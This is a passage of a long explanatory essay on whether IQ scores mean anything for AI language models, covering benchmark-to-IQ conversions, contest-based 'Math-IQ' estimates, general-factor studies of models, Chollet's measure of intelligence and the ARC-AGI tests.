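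Even these questions may not be entirely new to the models. Lott hasn't published the puzzles, but he has to send them to the companies' computers each time a model takes the test. According to CryptoSlate, TrackingAI accepts that indirect exposure is possible, and that models may have learned the general format of such puzzles elsewhere. That could help them solve new puzzles, just as practising similar ones helps people.

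OpenAI has released stronger models since July. The blogger thezvi writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra has very high intelligence and "very low wisdom", because it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. A pattern puzzle would reveal only the intelligence.

### Converting benchmarks to an IQ

AI IQ, a website created by the engineer and investor Ryan Shea, doesn't give models an IQ test at all. VentureBeat described its method in May 2026. Shea takes 12 existing benchmarks and sorts them into four groups: abstract puzzles, mathematics, programming and academic questions. For each benchmark he draws a curve that converts every possible result into an IQ. A model's overall IQ is the average of its scores for the four groups:

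IQ = ¼ (abstract + mathematical + programming + academic).

The site sets a lower ceiling for benchmarks that are easy or may have been in models' training data, so they can't raise a score too far. A model needs results in at least two groups, and missing results lower its score. In mid-May GPT-5.5 came first with about 136, ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 with 132 and GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 131 each. The site put GPT-4 Turbo, from late 2023, at 75.

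The curves are the weak point, because Shea set them by hand, without a norm sample. A norm sample would hardly help with the hardest benchmarks, since people with IQs of 90 and 130 would both score about zero on research-level mathematics. So the 136 is Shea's estimate of how intelligent a person would have to be to do what GPT-5.5 does, and someone with different intuitions could draw other curves and get 120 or 150. One critic complained of a "complete lack of transparency". VentureBeat considers this partly unfair, because the site lists its benchmarks and shows the shape of each curve, but agrees that Shea hasn't published the data and formulas needed to reproduce the scores.

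Averaging causes a further problem, which affects the rarity of the score. It is more unusual for a person to score 136 on average across four abilities than to score 136 on one of them, because most people who excel at one are closer to average at the others. Suppose that each pair of abilities has a correlation of 0.6. The average of the four then has a standard deviation of

15 × √((1 + 3 × 0.6) / 4) ≈ 12.5,

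and an average of 136 is 36 / 12.5 ≈ 2.9 of these standard deviations above the mean. On a proper IQ scale that is a score of about 143, which one person in nearly 500 reaches, rather than one in 122. Test makers avoid the problem by working out the norms for the overall score separately. Even if all of Shea's curves were right, his average would therefore be too low as a measure of rarity.

The main complaint in May was that AI is too "jagged" for a single number, meaning that a model can do very well at one task and badly at a similar one. A model with group scores of 160, 150, 134 and 100 gets the same overall score, 136, as a model that scores 136 in every group. A user on X pointed out that GPT-5.5 still failed half the time on ClockBench, a test of reading clocks. Models are still uneven. *Google Launches 'Humanity's First Exam' to Test AI Reliability* (Levytam, 2026) describes a Google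 DeepMind test that asks simple questions several times with slight variations, on which the top models still make mistakes.

Another critic wrote "ARC AGI 3 disagrees", referring to a benchmark of unfamiliar game-like environments that a player has to figure out. That objection held for only a few months. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7 percent in September with the standard software and 99.9 percent with software that let it keep more of its earlier reasoning. If Shea added this benchmark, the IQ score he gave the model would depend on which result he used.

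Shea's benchmarks also have ceilings. According to *Mapping IQ, MMLU, MMLU-Pro, GPQA, HLE*, Anthropic said in June 2026 that GPQA Diamond, one of the 12, was saturated and that it planned to stop reporting results on it. When the best models all get nearly everything right, a benchmark no longer distinguishes between them, and Shea has to add harder benchmarks and draw new curves.

Some three-digit scores for machines are not IQs. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives that model 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index combines many benchmarks to compare models with one another, and its scale is not set so that a group of people averages 100, as an IQ scale is.

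### Counting the people who could do as well

*What AI scores (while we can still keep score)*, a post from August 2026, bases IQ scores on how few people can match a machine's result, without using IQ questions or conversion curves. Under this method, a result that only one person in 741 can match is equivalent to an IQ of 145. The post applies this to mathematics, because contests show how many people reach each level. These include the AIME, an American exam for strong students, and the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for the best school pupils of each country. About 4.1 million people are born in the United States each year, which gives the following ladder.

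| Achievement | Americans per year | Rarity | "Math-IQ" | First AI to reach it, according to the post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualifying for the AIME | about 7,000 | 1 in 600 | 144 | o1 (2024) |
| Place in the IMO team | 6 | 1 in 680,000 | 170 | AlphaProof (2024) |
| IMO gold medal | about 5 | 1 in 820,000 | 171 | Gemini Deep Think (2025) |
| Perfect IMO score | about 0.5 | 1 in 8 million | 177 | Celia and dots-note 3.0 (2026) |

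The arithmetic is correct, but it uses the rarity of winning a place or a medal rather than the rarity of mathematical ability. The rules allow every country six members on its IMO team, including Iceland, where only about 4,500 children are born each year. By the same calculation, one Icelander in 750 makes the team and has a Math-IQ of 145, while an American who does equally well has 170.

The contestants are also far from a random sample. Most of the 4.1 million never train for a mathematics contest, and many never hear of one. If only a tenth of those who could achieve a perfect score with training ever try, the ability is ten times as common as the achievement, and the IQ estimate falls from 177 to 171. If only one in a hundred tries, it falls to 163. Repeat contestants push the estimate too low, because a gifted pupil can compete in several years and the table counts her each time.

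Even if the rarity were correct, it would apply only to contest mathematics. If skill in such contests has a correlation of 0.7 with IQ, a person whose contest skill is 77 points above average on the IQ scale would have an expected IQ of about 100 + 0.7 × 77 ≈ 154. The post's label "Math-IQ" reflects this limit, but headlines might omit it. By the same method, a pocket calculator has an "arithmetic-IQ" of more than 195, because it multiplies ten-digit numbers faster than anyone alive. The method can also produce a very different score from an ordinary test. It gives o1 at least 144, whereas its 25 right answers on the Mensa Norway puzzles were worth about 121.

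The top figure depends on a claim that the olympiad's organisers still need to confirm. According to the post, two Chinese systems, Huawei's Celia and Xiaohongshu's dots-note 3.0, scored 42 out of 42 in July 2026 under the same official grading as the human contestants. Official grading matters because companies can also have their models' answers marked privately. In 2025 OpenAI and Google both reported 35 points, but the post credits the gold medal to Google's Gemini Deep Think, whose answers the olympiad's own coordinators had graded. If the 2026 scores were not officially graded, the highest confirmed Math-IQ would be 171. If the perfect scores are genuine, the post accepts that the true figure could be higher, because 42 is the maximum score.

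Once a machine does better than everyone, it can no longer be scored by counting the people who do as well. The post suggests then asking the machine to write questions that no human expert can answer, even with other software, but whose answers people can easily check. A commenter objected that it is easy to construct problems with a known solution that is hard to find but simple to check. For example, anyone with an ordinary computer can multiply two very large prime numbers and ask for the factors.

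## Does an IQ score mean the same for a machine as for a person?

The Mensa Norway test gives people 25 minutes to choose shapes that complete patterns. A person's score matters only because it is related to their other abilities, and psychologists have measured how closely. A language model's score on the same puzzles doesn't show whether that relation also holds for the model.

### Why a puzzle test is informative about people

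The psychologist Charles Spearman reported in 1904 that people's scores on different mental tests are correlated, and proposed that a single general ability, g, explains the correlation (Krakauer, 2026, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*). The average correlation across a wide range of mental tests is about 0.45 to 0.50, according to *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024).

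A correlation of 0.5 lets us guess one score from another. If a person scores 130 on one test, then for a second test

- expected score = 100 + 0.5 × 30 = 115
- standard deviation around that figure = 15 × √(1 − 0.5²) ≈ 13.

About two thirds of the people who score 130 on the first test will therefore score between 102 and 128 on the second. This is a rough guess, but it is better than assuming everyone will score 100.

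Several tests together measure g much better than one does. Suppose that g accounts for half of the differences between people on each test, close to the 40 to 50 percent that psychologists usually find, and that the rest is peculiar to that test. A single test then correlates with g at √0.5 ≈ 0.71. The overall IQ on the third edition of the Wechsler scale combines eleven tests. If we add up eleven tests like the one above, the parts peculiar to each mostly cancel out and the correlation rises to 0.96.

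The scores also predict things outside the test, a property psychologists call predictive validity. Krakauer cites evidence that g strongly predicts how well people do in education and at work, as well as their health. An employer can use a puzzle test without a theory of intelligence, as long as she knows that people with high scores have usually done the job better.

Psychologists still disagree about why the tests correlate. Spearman thought of g as a kind of mental energy. Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that each test draws on many small mental processes, and that two tests correlate because they share some of them. If there are 100 independent processes and each test uses a random 50, two tests will share about 25, which gives a correlation of about 25/50 = 0.5 without any general ability. Both explanations are about how human minds work, and the correlations come from testing people.

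### Equal scores, unequal abilities

Test makers need new questions and a new norm sample for each group because a test for adults is unlikely to reveal much about four-year-olds, as MIT Technology Review's *IQ test result advanced AI machine matches four year old childs score* (2015) explains.

Before comparing scores across two groups, psychologists check for measurement invariance. A test is invariant if it measures the same thing in the same way in both groups, so that equal scores mean equal ability. Suppose a test has 40 puzzles, and a person whose ability is *a* standard deviations above the human average solves this many:

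expected number right = 20 + 5a.

A person who solves 30 is probably two standard deviations above average, which is an IQ of 130. Now suppose that developers have trained some programs on thousands of similar puzzles, and that for these programs

expected number right = 30 + 5a.

A program that solves 30 puzzles then has only average ability, although the conversion table also gives it an IQ of 130. If the programs use a special routine that works equally well whatever their other abilities, the formula becomes 30 + 0a, and we can't infer anything about *a* from the score.

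In practice nobody can observe *a* directly, so psychologists also compare the answers to individual questions. Here are two invented test-takers with the same total:

| | Right out of 20 easy puzzles | Right out of 20 hard puzzles | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 19 | 6 | 25 |
| Machine | 9 | 16 | 25 |

A puzzle counts as hard if few people solve it. A person who could solve 16 of the hard ones would solve nearly all of the easy ones too. The machine must be doing something different, so we can't expect it to resemble the person in other ways just because their total scores are equal.

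Real models have shown this kind of unevenness. Claude 4.6 Opus scored 130 on the Mensa puzzles in words and 82 on the same puzzles in pictures. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes a 2025 study in which researchers from Apple made small changes to mathematics problems. In a problem about how many kiwis a boy picks over three days, they added the irrelevant detail that five of the kiwis were a bit smaller than average. All the models they tested did substantially worse on the altered problems. Newer models may cope better, but the study shows that a high score on one set of problems need not carry over even to very similar ones.

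### A student's program with an average IQ

An extreme case is much older than language models. *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests* (Sanghi and Dowe, 2003) describes a program of about 960 lines that scored close to the human average. The program was a third-year student project that took a quarter of a semester's work.

The program recognised each type of question from fixed phrases such as "What is the next number in the sequence", and a small change of wording could make it fail. For a number series, it checked a few common patterns. In 3, 5, 9, 17, 33, for example, each number is twice the previous one minus 1, so the next is 65. It also solved puzzles that ask for letters that complete one word and begin another. Somebody had to retype "wi..nt" as "2-wi-nt" before the program could search a list of 25,143 words and find "se", which makes "wise" and "sent".

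The program couldn't handle pictures, grids of numbers, codes or questions about directions. For these, Sanghi and Dowe gave it the average score for random guessing, such as a quarter of a point for a question with four options. Its results on twelve tests were as follows.

| Test | Program's score |
|---|---|
| Eight tests by the psychologist Hans Eysenck | 95 to 112.5 |
| A.C.E. I.Q. Test | 108 |
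| Testedich.de | 84 |
| A test from Norway | 60 |
| I.Q. Test Labs | 59 |

The average of 96 depends heavily on Eysenck's tests, on which the program averaged about 106. It averaged 78 on the other four. Sanghi and Dowe found that it did well on tests with a lot of mathematics and logic, and badly on those that required general knowledge and language. People's scores vary between tests too, but much less. If two IQ tests correlate at 0.8, a person's two scores will typically differ by about 10 points, not 50.

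A person with an IQ of 96 can hold a conversation, follow a recipe and learn a job. The program couldn't even tell who is tallest if A is taller than B and B is taller than C, because the student had not yet written that part. Its score was a roughly correct count of right answers, but it was useless for predicting what else the program could do.

Sanghi and Dowe wrote that some readers might conclude that the program was intelligent, but they offered another explanation, that IQ tests are fairly easy to automate because giving one takes little more than a list of questions with known answers. The next question on an IQ test is the same whatever the last answer was, whereas a human interviewer can follow up on an odd reply. Later programs of this kind scored higher. Gizmag reported that one by Claes Strannegård, a researcher in Gothenburg, reached 150 on non-verbal questions such as number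 series.

### No average machine

After IBM's program Watson beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, the psychologist Douglas Detterman challenged computer scientists to let experts give their machines a specially written set of IQ tests. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, replied that a student's program had already passed such tests, and that this showed what was wrong with the idea. Psychologists had spent a century refining IQ tests for people, and had assumed many abilities that almost all people share. A person who can complete a number series can also understand a simple instruction, so nobody needs to test both.

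Detterman's experts could have chosen only questions that the program failed. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo compare such a test to a CAPTCHA, the distorted letters that visitors to a website must read to prove they are human. The test would separate people from the machines of the day, but the experts would have to replace it whenever the machines improved, and there would be no particular reason to think it measured intelligence.

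Their more basic objection is that "there is no normative population of machines". People are similar enough for an average person to make sense, but machines can behave in any way somebody can program, so their average depends entirely on which machines we count. We also can't judge how hard a question is by how few machines solve it, since a programmer could build any number of machines that solve it and fail easy questions.

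For the same reason, they argue, a question that measures g well in people may measure it poorly in machines. Completing a series is closely related to g in people, yet a short program can do it. Most programs in 2012 could not read distorted letters, though that ability probably has little to do with g.

Unlike the student's program, today's language models can hold a conversation, write software and prove theorems as well as solve puzzles, so a high score no longer reflects an isolated skill. This removes the most embarrassing counterexample, but machines still lack a norm population. Researchers have since looked for one among the models themselves.

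### Do machines have a general factor?

Gabriel Alfour (2023) argues in *There is no IQ for AI* that an IQ score does not mean the same for a machine as for a person. If machines had something like g, he says, we could test a model on a few random tasks and predict what else it could do and which abilities would come next. But machines have gained abilities in what people would consider the wrong order. They mastered chess and logic, which people once thought were the height of intelligence, long before they could write a paragraph. The models of 2023 could write rhyming poetry but failed to count the letter *i* in "inconspicuous".

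Several commenters replied that Alfour was asking for too much. A general factor requires only that models that are better at one task tend to be better at others. Abilities don't have to appear in the same order as in humans, and nobody has to be able to predict a particular new ability. GPT-4 was better than earlier models at many things at once, as we would expect if there were a general factor.

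Ilić and Gignac tested the idea with scores from a public website. After removing near-duplicates from 3,862 language models, they compared the remaining 591 on 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialised knowledge. The correlations between tests were all positive and averaged 0.73, well above the 0.45 to 0.50 usual in people. A general factor accounted for about 66 percent of the variance.

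Part of the difference comes from the tests. Half of them had 300 questions or more, which would exhaust a person, and longer tests give more reliable scores. When Ilić and Gignac used only the six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63. Also, none of the tests involved spatial puzzles, and similar tests correlate more strongly. But even among the verbal parts of the Wechsler scale, the average correlation is only 0.55 to 0.60.

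The rest of the structure matched the human one less closely. Ilić and Gignac had expected four narrower factors below the general one, taken from the standard theory of human abilities, but they found only one narrower factor, which combined reading and knowledge. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) had earlier analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and concluded that three factors, for reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling, described the results better than a single factor.

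### Relatives and generations

The percentages also depend on which models the researchers count. One of Alfour's commenters quoted an early version of Ilić and Gignac's study, in which a single factor accounted for 85 percent of the variance across 1,232 models. Others objected that many of these were slightly different versions of the same base model. A psychologist who tested 50 people and 1,000 of their clones would have far less evidence than one who tested 1,050 unrelated people. The 2024 study reduced this problem, partly by removing models with similar names and the same size, but related models with different names could remain.

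Another difficulty is that new models are better than old ones at nearly everything. Among children aged five to twelve, those with bigger feet know more words, because both increase with age. Suppose that four generations of models average 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent on each of two tests. Within each generation the scores have a standard deviation of 10, and the two tests are unrelated. The variance between generations is 500 and the variance within them is 100, so across all the models the correlation is

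500 / (500 + 100) ≈ 0.83.

The two tests would seem closely related, even though a model's score on one would not indicate how well it did on the other compared with models from the same period.

Krakauer examined whether the general factor in models' scores is just a result of progress over time. He used 19 well-known models and five tests of general knowledge, mathematics, programming and science. One factor accounted for 90 percent of the variance in scores. After he removed the part of each score that a model's release date predicted, the figure fell to 77 percent, so progress over time does not fully explain the general factor.

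Krakauer also thinks the main factor has weakened. It accounted for 92 percent of the variance among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and for 77 percent among seven from the following six months. He attributes the fall to companies starting to specialise, for example by training models for programming or for long chains of reasoning. When he shuffled such small sets of scores at random, one shuffle in twenty produced a main factor that accounted for 58 percent or more. Both of his figures are clearly above that level, but with only seven models in each group, the fall could easily be chance. For the period after September 2024 he had only four models with enough results, which he says is too few for a statistical test.

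So Alfour was probably wrong that machines have no general factor, at least for recent language models. His observation about the order of abilities still holds, because a factor that ranks models against one another doesn't show which tasks will be hard for all of them.

### Why it need not be the human factor

Test scores can correlate for different reasons in machines than in people. Larger language models tend to do better, and Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between a model's size and its general factor score. Developers also train their models on much of the same text and know in advance which tests others will use to judge the models. None of this explains why some people do better than others on a Wechsler test. A commenter on *Contra Alexander on the Bitter Lesson and IQ* suggests that people have a general factor largely because their brains have roughly the same design,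 and that the only general factor in AI is the amount of computation.

The post imagines a "football quotient" with a written part and a physical part. Among people, scores on the two parts would probably correlate, because those who play a lot also learn the rules and tactics. A language model could get full marks on the written part but would fail the physical part because it has no body. The correlation, though real among people, would wrongly predict that the model plays well.

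Researchers have also reported general factors in dogs, orangutans and mice, and *Possible evidence for the Law of General Intelligence in honeybees (Apis mellifera)* (2024) reports signs of one in bees. This factor ranks a bee only among other bees, so a bee two standard deviations above the average bee doesn't have an IQ of 130. We would need other evidence to compare it with people. Similarly, we can use the general factor among language models to show that one model is more capable than another, but not that either matches a person with a given IQ.

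Ilić and Gignac also leave open whether their factor represents intelligence or only achievement. They take intelligence to involve solving new problems, and a model trained on most of the internet may be given few problems that are really new to it. The same doubt arises with a person who has practised IQ puzzles for years, though a language model has had more practice than any person.

Researchers could find out what a puzzle score means for machines the way psychologists did for people, by giving many different models both puzzles and practical work and seeing how closely the two sets of results agree. A score of 130 might turn out to go with excellent programming and poor planning, or the other way round. The findings could soon be out of date because developers replace models every few months and change how they train them.

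Such researchers would also have to decide whether to test a model alone or with its tools. Many models now use calculators, search engines and programs they write themselves. Krakauer compares testing them without these tools to measuring a literate person's intelligence while forbidding her to write anything down. Human test-takers don't get these tools either, but their scores are compared with those of a norm sample who also worked without them. No norm sample exists for people using a search engine and a programming language, so there is no human baseline for the score of a model with tools.

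### Can people write a test that is too hard for them?

If the authors of a test had to solve every question before including it, the test could never measure abilities much above their own. But an author can start from the answer. Suppose she makes up the rule that each number is the sum of the two before it plus its position in the series. Starting with 1 and 2, she gets 2 + 1 + 3 = 6, then 6 + 2 + 4 = 12, then 12 + 6 + 5 = 23, and so on. She asks what comes next in

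1, 2, 6, 12, 23.

The person who sets the question needs only addition to know that the answer is 41, while the test-taker has to discover the rule. With a more complicated rule, she could easily set a question that she couldn't have solved herself.

Hernández-Orallo and a colleague used this method in 1998 for the C-test, a set of series puzzles. They measured the difficulty of each series as roughly the number of instructions in the shortest program that generates it, an idea based on Kolmogorov complexity. They found series that needed fewer than 7 instructions trivial and those that needed more than 14 very hard, so they used the range from 7 to 14. They could also have generated series that needed 20 or 30.

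People's results on the C-test correlated strongly with their IQ scores. The test also seemed applicable to any mind, because its measure of difficulty came from mathematics rather than a norm sample. Then the student's program scored slightly better than people, solving even some of the most complex series. The test could include questions above its designers' own level, but a question that is hard for people may be easy for a simple program that happens to have the right routine.

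*What AI scores (while we can still keep score)* proposes that the machine, rather than people, write the test questions. A machine would count as superintelligent if it wrote questions it could already answer, and people could check the answers but not find them. The post's example is a disproof of the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem about equations. The post describes this and several other mathematical results from 2026 as plausible evidence that machines have reached this level in mathematics.

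The commenter who objected that such questions are easy to construct gave the example of the "Jewish problems", which Soviet examiners used in oral entrance exams to keep Jewish students out of university mathematics. The problems had short, simple solutions that were extremely hard to find, so an examiner could reject a brilliant applicant without being as good a mathematician. Someone replied that experts who can use software and language models are much harder to defeat than applicants under pressure in an oral exam.

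Another commenter's example is harder to answer. A hash function turns any text into a short code, and nobody knows how to work back from the code to the text. Suppose a simple script picks 20 random letters and displays their code, and the task is to find the letters. There are 26²⁰, or about 2 × 10²⁸, possibilities, so a computer trying a billion billion per second would need around 630 years to try them all. Anyone can check the right answer instantly. The script would therefore pass the test, though a beginner could write it in a few minutes.

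The person whose suggestion started the discussion would require questions that people can't solve but another AI can. This excludes the hash function, since other machines can't reverse it either. It also makes the test more useful, because a question that no test-taker can solve doesn't distinguish between them. But people can show that a question is too hard for them only by trying and failing, and someone may succeed later.

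Even a good test couldn't give a machine an IQ if no person could solve any of its questions. Everyone in the norm sample would score zero, so there would be no spread of human results from which to calculate a standard deviation. If one machine solved 30 of the questions and another solved 12, we could conclude that the first is better at them, but not how many IQ points separate the two machines or how far either is above a person with an IQ of 150.

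## Does a machine's high score show that its designers have that IQ?

A language model's score of 150 on an IQ test doesn't show that any of its designers would score 150. That would follow only if a creator were always at least as intelligent as what it creates, and neither evolution nor the record of learning machines supports that rule.

The score can't serve as evidence for the creator principle either. If GPT-5.4 Pro scored 150, it would be circular to infer from the principle that its designers have IQs of at least 150, and then cite their IQs as confirmation of the principle. Nobody tested the designers, so their supposed 150 comes only from the principle itself. To get evidence, a psychologist would have to test the designers separately and compare their scores with the model's.

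### One company, very different scores

One company's models often have very different scores. In June 2025, Voronoi ranked OpenAI's o3 first with 135, while the company's GPT-4o, working from pictures, scored 63. If these scores estimated the designers' IQ, OpenAI's designers would be in both the top and bottom 1 percent of people. Two months earlier, o3 was 52 points ahead of GPT-4o even on Lott's private test, according to CryptoSlate.

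A defender can correctly reply that the principle only sets a minimum for the creator's intelligence. A clever person can build a stupid machine, so GPT-4o's score of 63 is irrelevant and only the company's best model counts. Different scores at the same time therefore don't refute the principle.

The reply is harder to defend when the best score changes. OpenAI's best result on the public test rose from 85 in March 2024 to 136 in April 2025 and 150 in April 2026. Adults don't gain 65 IQ points in two years, so the designers' intelligence could have kept pace only if OpenAI had kept replacing its best people with much more intelligent ones. It is more plausible that some of the designers had very high IQs all along. In that case, their intelligence stayed the same and something else must have raised the scores, such as better training methods or more computing power. A defender of the reply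 then has to explain why these would stop working as soon as a model reached its designers' level.

If a machine's score showed that its designers had that IQ, the highest scores would require designers who almost certainly don't exist. We should expect only about one living person to score above 195, so if three companies each built a model that scored 200, each would need someone even rarer. The Mensa Norway puzzles are too easy to produce a score of 200. But if we rate machines by how few people can match them, a pocket calculator already exceeds 195 at arithmetic, and nobody infers that its engineers do too.

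### What a high score does tell us about the designers

A high score is still some evidence that the designers are competent, because they had to choose a training method, gather suitable data, find their own mistakes and recognise when a new version was better than the last.

Whether the score is also evidence of a very high IQ depends on how much more often teams with such people succeed. Suppose that half of all AI laboratories have a designer with an IQ above 145 and that, for laboratories of each size, the chances of building a top-scoring model are as follows. (All these figures are invented.)

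| | Rich laboratory | Small laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success with such a designer | 60% | 2% |
| Chance of success without one | 50% | 1% |
| Share of successful laboratories that have one | 55% | 67% |

The last row follows from Bayes's rule for revising a probability given new evidence. Out of 200 rich laboratories, 100 have a designer with an IQ above 145, and 60 of these succeed. Of the other 100, 50 succeed. So 60 of the 110 successful laboratories, or about 55 percent, have such a designer. The probability was 50 percent before we knew the score, so the model's success is only weak evidence of a designer with that IQ. Success on a small budget would be stronger evidence, because money can't explain it.

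If rich laboratories without such a designer succeeded only 6 percent of the time, the same calculation would give 91 percent, and a high score would be strong evidence. The real chances are unknown, but there is good reason to think that much of the difference between models has other causes. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, notes that language models kept improving on benchmarks for years with no change in their basic design, purely because developers used more data and computing power.

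Computing power also matters after training. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3 had scored 88 percent on ARC-AGI-1, a test of visual puzzles. According to *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025), this run had practically unlimited computing power, and the comparable figure was 53 percent. OpenAI may have used different versions of o3 for the two results, so computing power may not explain the whole gap. For the same test in May 2025, *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) lists o3 at 53.0 percent and two other OpenAI models, o4-mini and o1-pro, at 41.8 and 23.3 percent, each with a particular setting for how much it reasons.

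Designers also build on other people's ideas. Researchers published the transformer, the basic design of today's language models, in 2017. The foundation's paper traces o1 to a method that DeepMind researchers had tried on GPT-3, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. OpenAI's designers deserve credit for turning these ideas into a product, but they did not have to be clever enough to invent everything in it.

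### The measured IQs of scientists

Anne Roe (1952) studied 64 men whom panels of experts had chosen as the most eminent researchers in their fields, which included physics, biology and the social sciences. Ordinary intelligence tests would have been too easy for them, so she used a special test with verbal, spatial and mathematical parts (Roe, 1951, *Psychological Tests of Research Scientists*). Its difficult questions came from the organisation that runs the SAT, the American college entrance exam. Doctoral students took both this test and a standard IQ test, so the scientists' results could be converted to IQs.

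*The Making of a Scientist* (Roe, 1953) reports that the median scientist scored 166 on the verbal part of the tests, 137 on the spatial part and 154 on the mathematical part. These scores are very high, but the group of students was too small to check the conversion at 166, a score that only one person in 185,000 should reach. The lowest score on any part was 121, close to the 126 that Feynman reported for himself. A person can evidently become an eminent scientist with an IQ that millions of others share.

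*Anne Roe's Studies of Eminent Scientists* (2016) finds her results broadly similar to those of the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, an American project that identifies gifted children and follows them for decades. One group in that project consisted of 320 people who, before the age of 13, were in the top 1 in 10,000 of their age for mathematical or verbal reasoning, a level that corresponds to an IQ of about 156. By the age of 38, many had done notable creative work or held important positions.

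Both studies suggest that people who do difficult intellectual work tend to have high IQs. We could therefore reasonably guess that AI developers score well above 100, but we would be basing the guess on their profession, and we could make it before they had built anything. Neither study shows how much a scientist's IQ affects the quality of what he makes. Roe's scientists were all eminent, so she couldn't compare them with less successful colleagues who had the same IQs.

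Nobody appears to have published measured IQs for the developers of any language model. Even if one company tested its whole staff, the results would not show whether more intelligent teams build higher-scoring models. Finding out would require IQ results and budgets from many teams, but only a few companies can afford to train the largest models.

### Whose ability does the score measure?

The opposite worry is that a high score may reflect the developers' work more than the machine's intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) imagines an engineer who works out how to solve an IQ question and writes the solution as a program. Chollet concludes that "the only intelligence at work here is the engineer's", and that the program is no more intelligent than the ink and paper used to write down a proof. His real example is ANALOGY, a 1960s program that solved geometric puzzles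 like those in IQ tests.

In this case we can almost infer the engineer's IQ from the program's score, because she did solve the puzzles. But she may have spent months on questions that other people must answer in 25 minutes, so the score still isn't her IQ. And if all the intelligence is hers, the score doesn't measure the machine's intelligence, so it can't be used to show that the machine has an intelligence of 150 and that its designer must therefore have at least as much.

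Chollet distinguishes skill, which is how well a system does a task, from intelligence, which is how efficiently it acquires new skills. In people, skill is a good sign of intelligence. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it, and someone who can learn chess can learn many other things. But a machine may have become skilled at a task without being able to learn anything else.

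Developers can give a program skill through built-in knowledge or through practice. Deep Blue's programmers supplied most of the knowledge it needed to play chess. Another program might start with no knowledge and store the right response to every situation it meets. In a new situation, it would look up the most similar one in its memory. With unlimited practice, such a program could master any video game without getting better at anything else.

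OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2, practised for the equivalent of 45,000 years and defeated top human players. When the public could play against it, within days people who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably. It could play with only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Because the program learned through practice, its designers didn't need to be good at the game. Its wins therefore don't measure the designers' skill at the game or the program's general ability to learn.

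### Chollet's formula

To correct for both kinds of help, Chollet proposes a formula. Leaving out some details, a system's intelligence is the average, over a range of tasks, of

skill × difficulty of generalising / (built-in knowledge + experience).

He measures these quantities with Kolmogorov complexity. Suppose the shortest program that plays a certain game well is 1,000 bits long. If a machine's initial state supplies 200 of those bits, its built-in knowledge is 200/1,000 = 0.2. Experience is the relevant new information the machine receives while practising, also divided by 1,000. The difficulty of generalising is the share of the program supplied by neither the machine's initial state nor the simplest perfect solution to the practice problems.

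Now suppose that two machines become equally skilled, which we count as 1, and that the difficulty is 0.5 for both. Each starts with built-in knowledge of 0.2. The first learns from experience of 0.3, and the second needs 1.8 because it is slow to absorb information and has to receive much of it repeatedly. The results are

- first machine: 1 × 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 1
- second machine: 1 × 0.5 / (0.2 + 1.8) = 0.25.

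The second machine plays just as well but has a quarter of the intelligence, as far as this game is concerned.

Nobody can calculate these figures exactly for a real machine, because no program can find the shortest program in every case. Somebody also has to decide which tasks to include and how much each counts. Chollet doesn't claim that his definition is the only valid one, and *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) questions whether everything people mean by intelligence comes down to learning efficiently. A patient wants a skilled surgeon, whether that surgeon needed 50 operations to learn or 500. Similarly, a machine that proves a new theorem has done something its makers had not, however much it practised. Chollet's formula helps predict how a machine will cope with unfamiliar work, but it doesn't show whether the machine can already do more than its makers.

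### Puzzles that the developers have not seen

A test can measure the machine rather than its makers only if neither knows the questions beforehand. Chollet calls the ability to handle situations that are new to both machine and makers "developer-aware generalization". To test it, he created the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to another grid. Chollet wrote most of the puzzles by hand so that no single trick would solve them all, and kept some private.

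Keeping the questions private stops a developer from solving them in advance, but doesn't stop a model from training on similar ones. A model can invent puzzles in the same style, solve them, check the solutions and learn from the correct ones, millions of times. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that something like this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and its successor, whether or not developers intended it. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, it presented the colours as numbers and didn't name the test. The model still wrote that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, the colours the test's designers use. This is good evidence that the model had seen ARC puzzles before, but it doesn't show how much they helped.

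*Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also asks whether o3's success on ARC-AGI-1 is evidence of intelligence, and outlines a different test. The foundation, which Chollet co-founded, responded to the problem with practice with a new kind of test, ARC-AGI-3, published in March 2026. It consists of small games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player gets no instructions and has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. The private games are deliberately different from the public ones, so that practising on the public ones helps less.

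The score depends on how few actions a player needs. For each level it is roughly

(actions a person needs / actions the machine needs)².

If a person needs 10 actions and the machine needs 100, the machine gets (10/100)² = 1 percent for that level. Random attempts therefore earn very little even if they eventually succeed. At least two ordinary people had solved every game on their first attempt, while the best model at the launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 percent.

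### The software around the model

A model plays a game through software called a harness, which sends it the game and passes its moves back. A harness can include a lot of human help. According to the foundation's paper, Opus 4.6 scored 0 percent on a version of one game without a special harness and 97.1 percent with one that researchers at Duke had built. On another game it scored 0 percent either way. The researchers had designed the harness with a few of the public games in mind, and their strategy suited the first game but not the second. The foundation doesn't want to measure how much human intelligence went into a harness, so it keeps results with specially designed ones off its official leaderboard.

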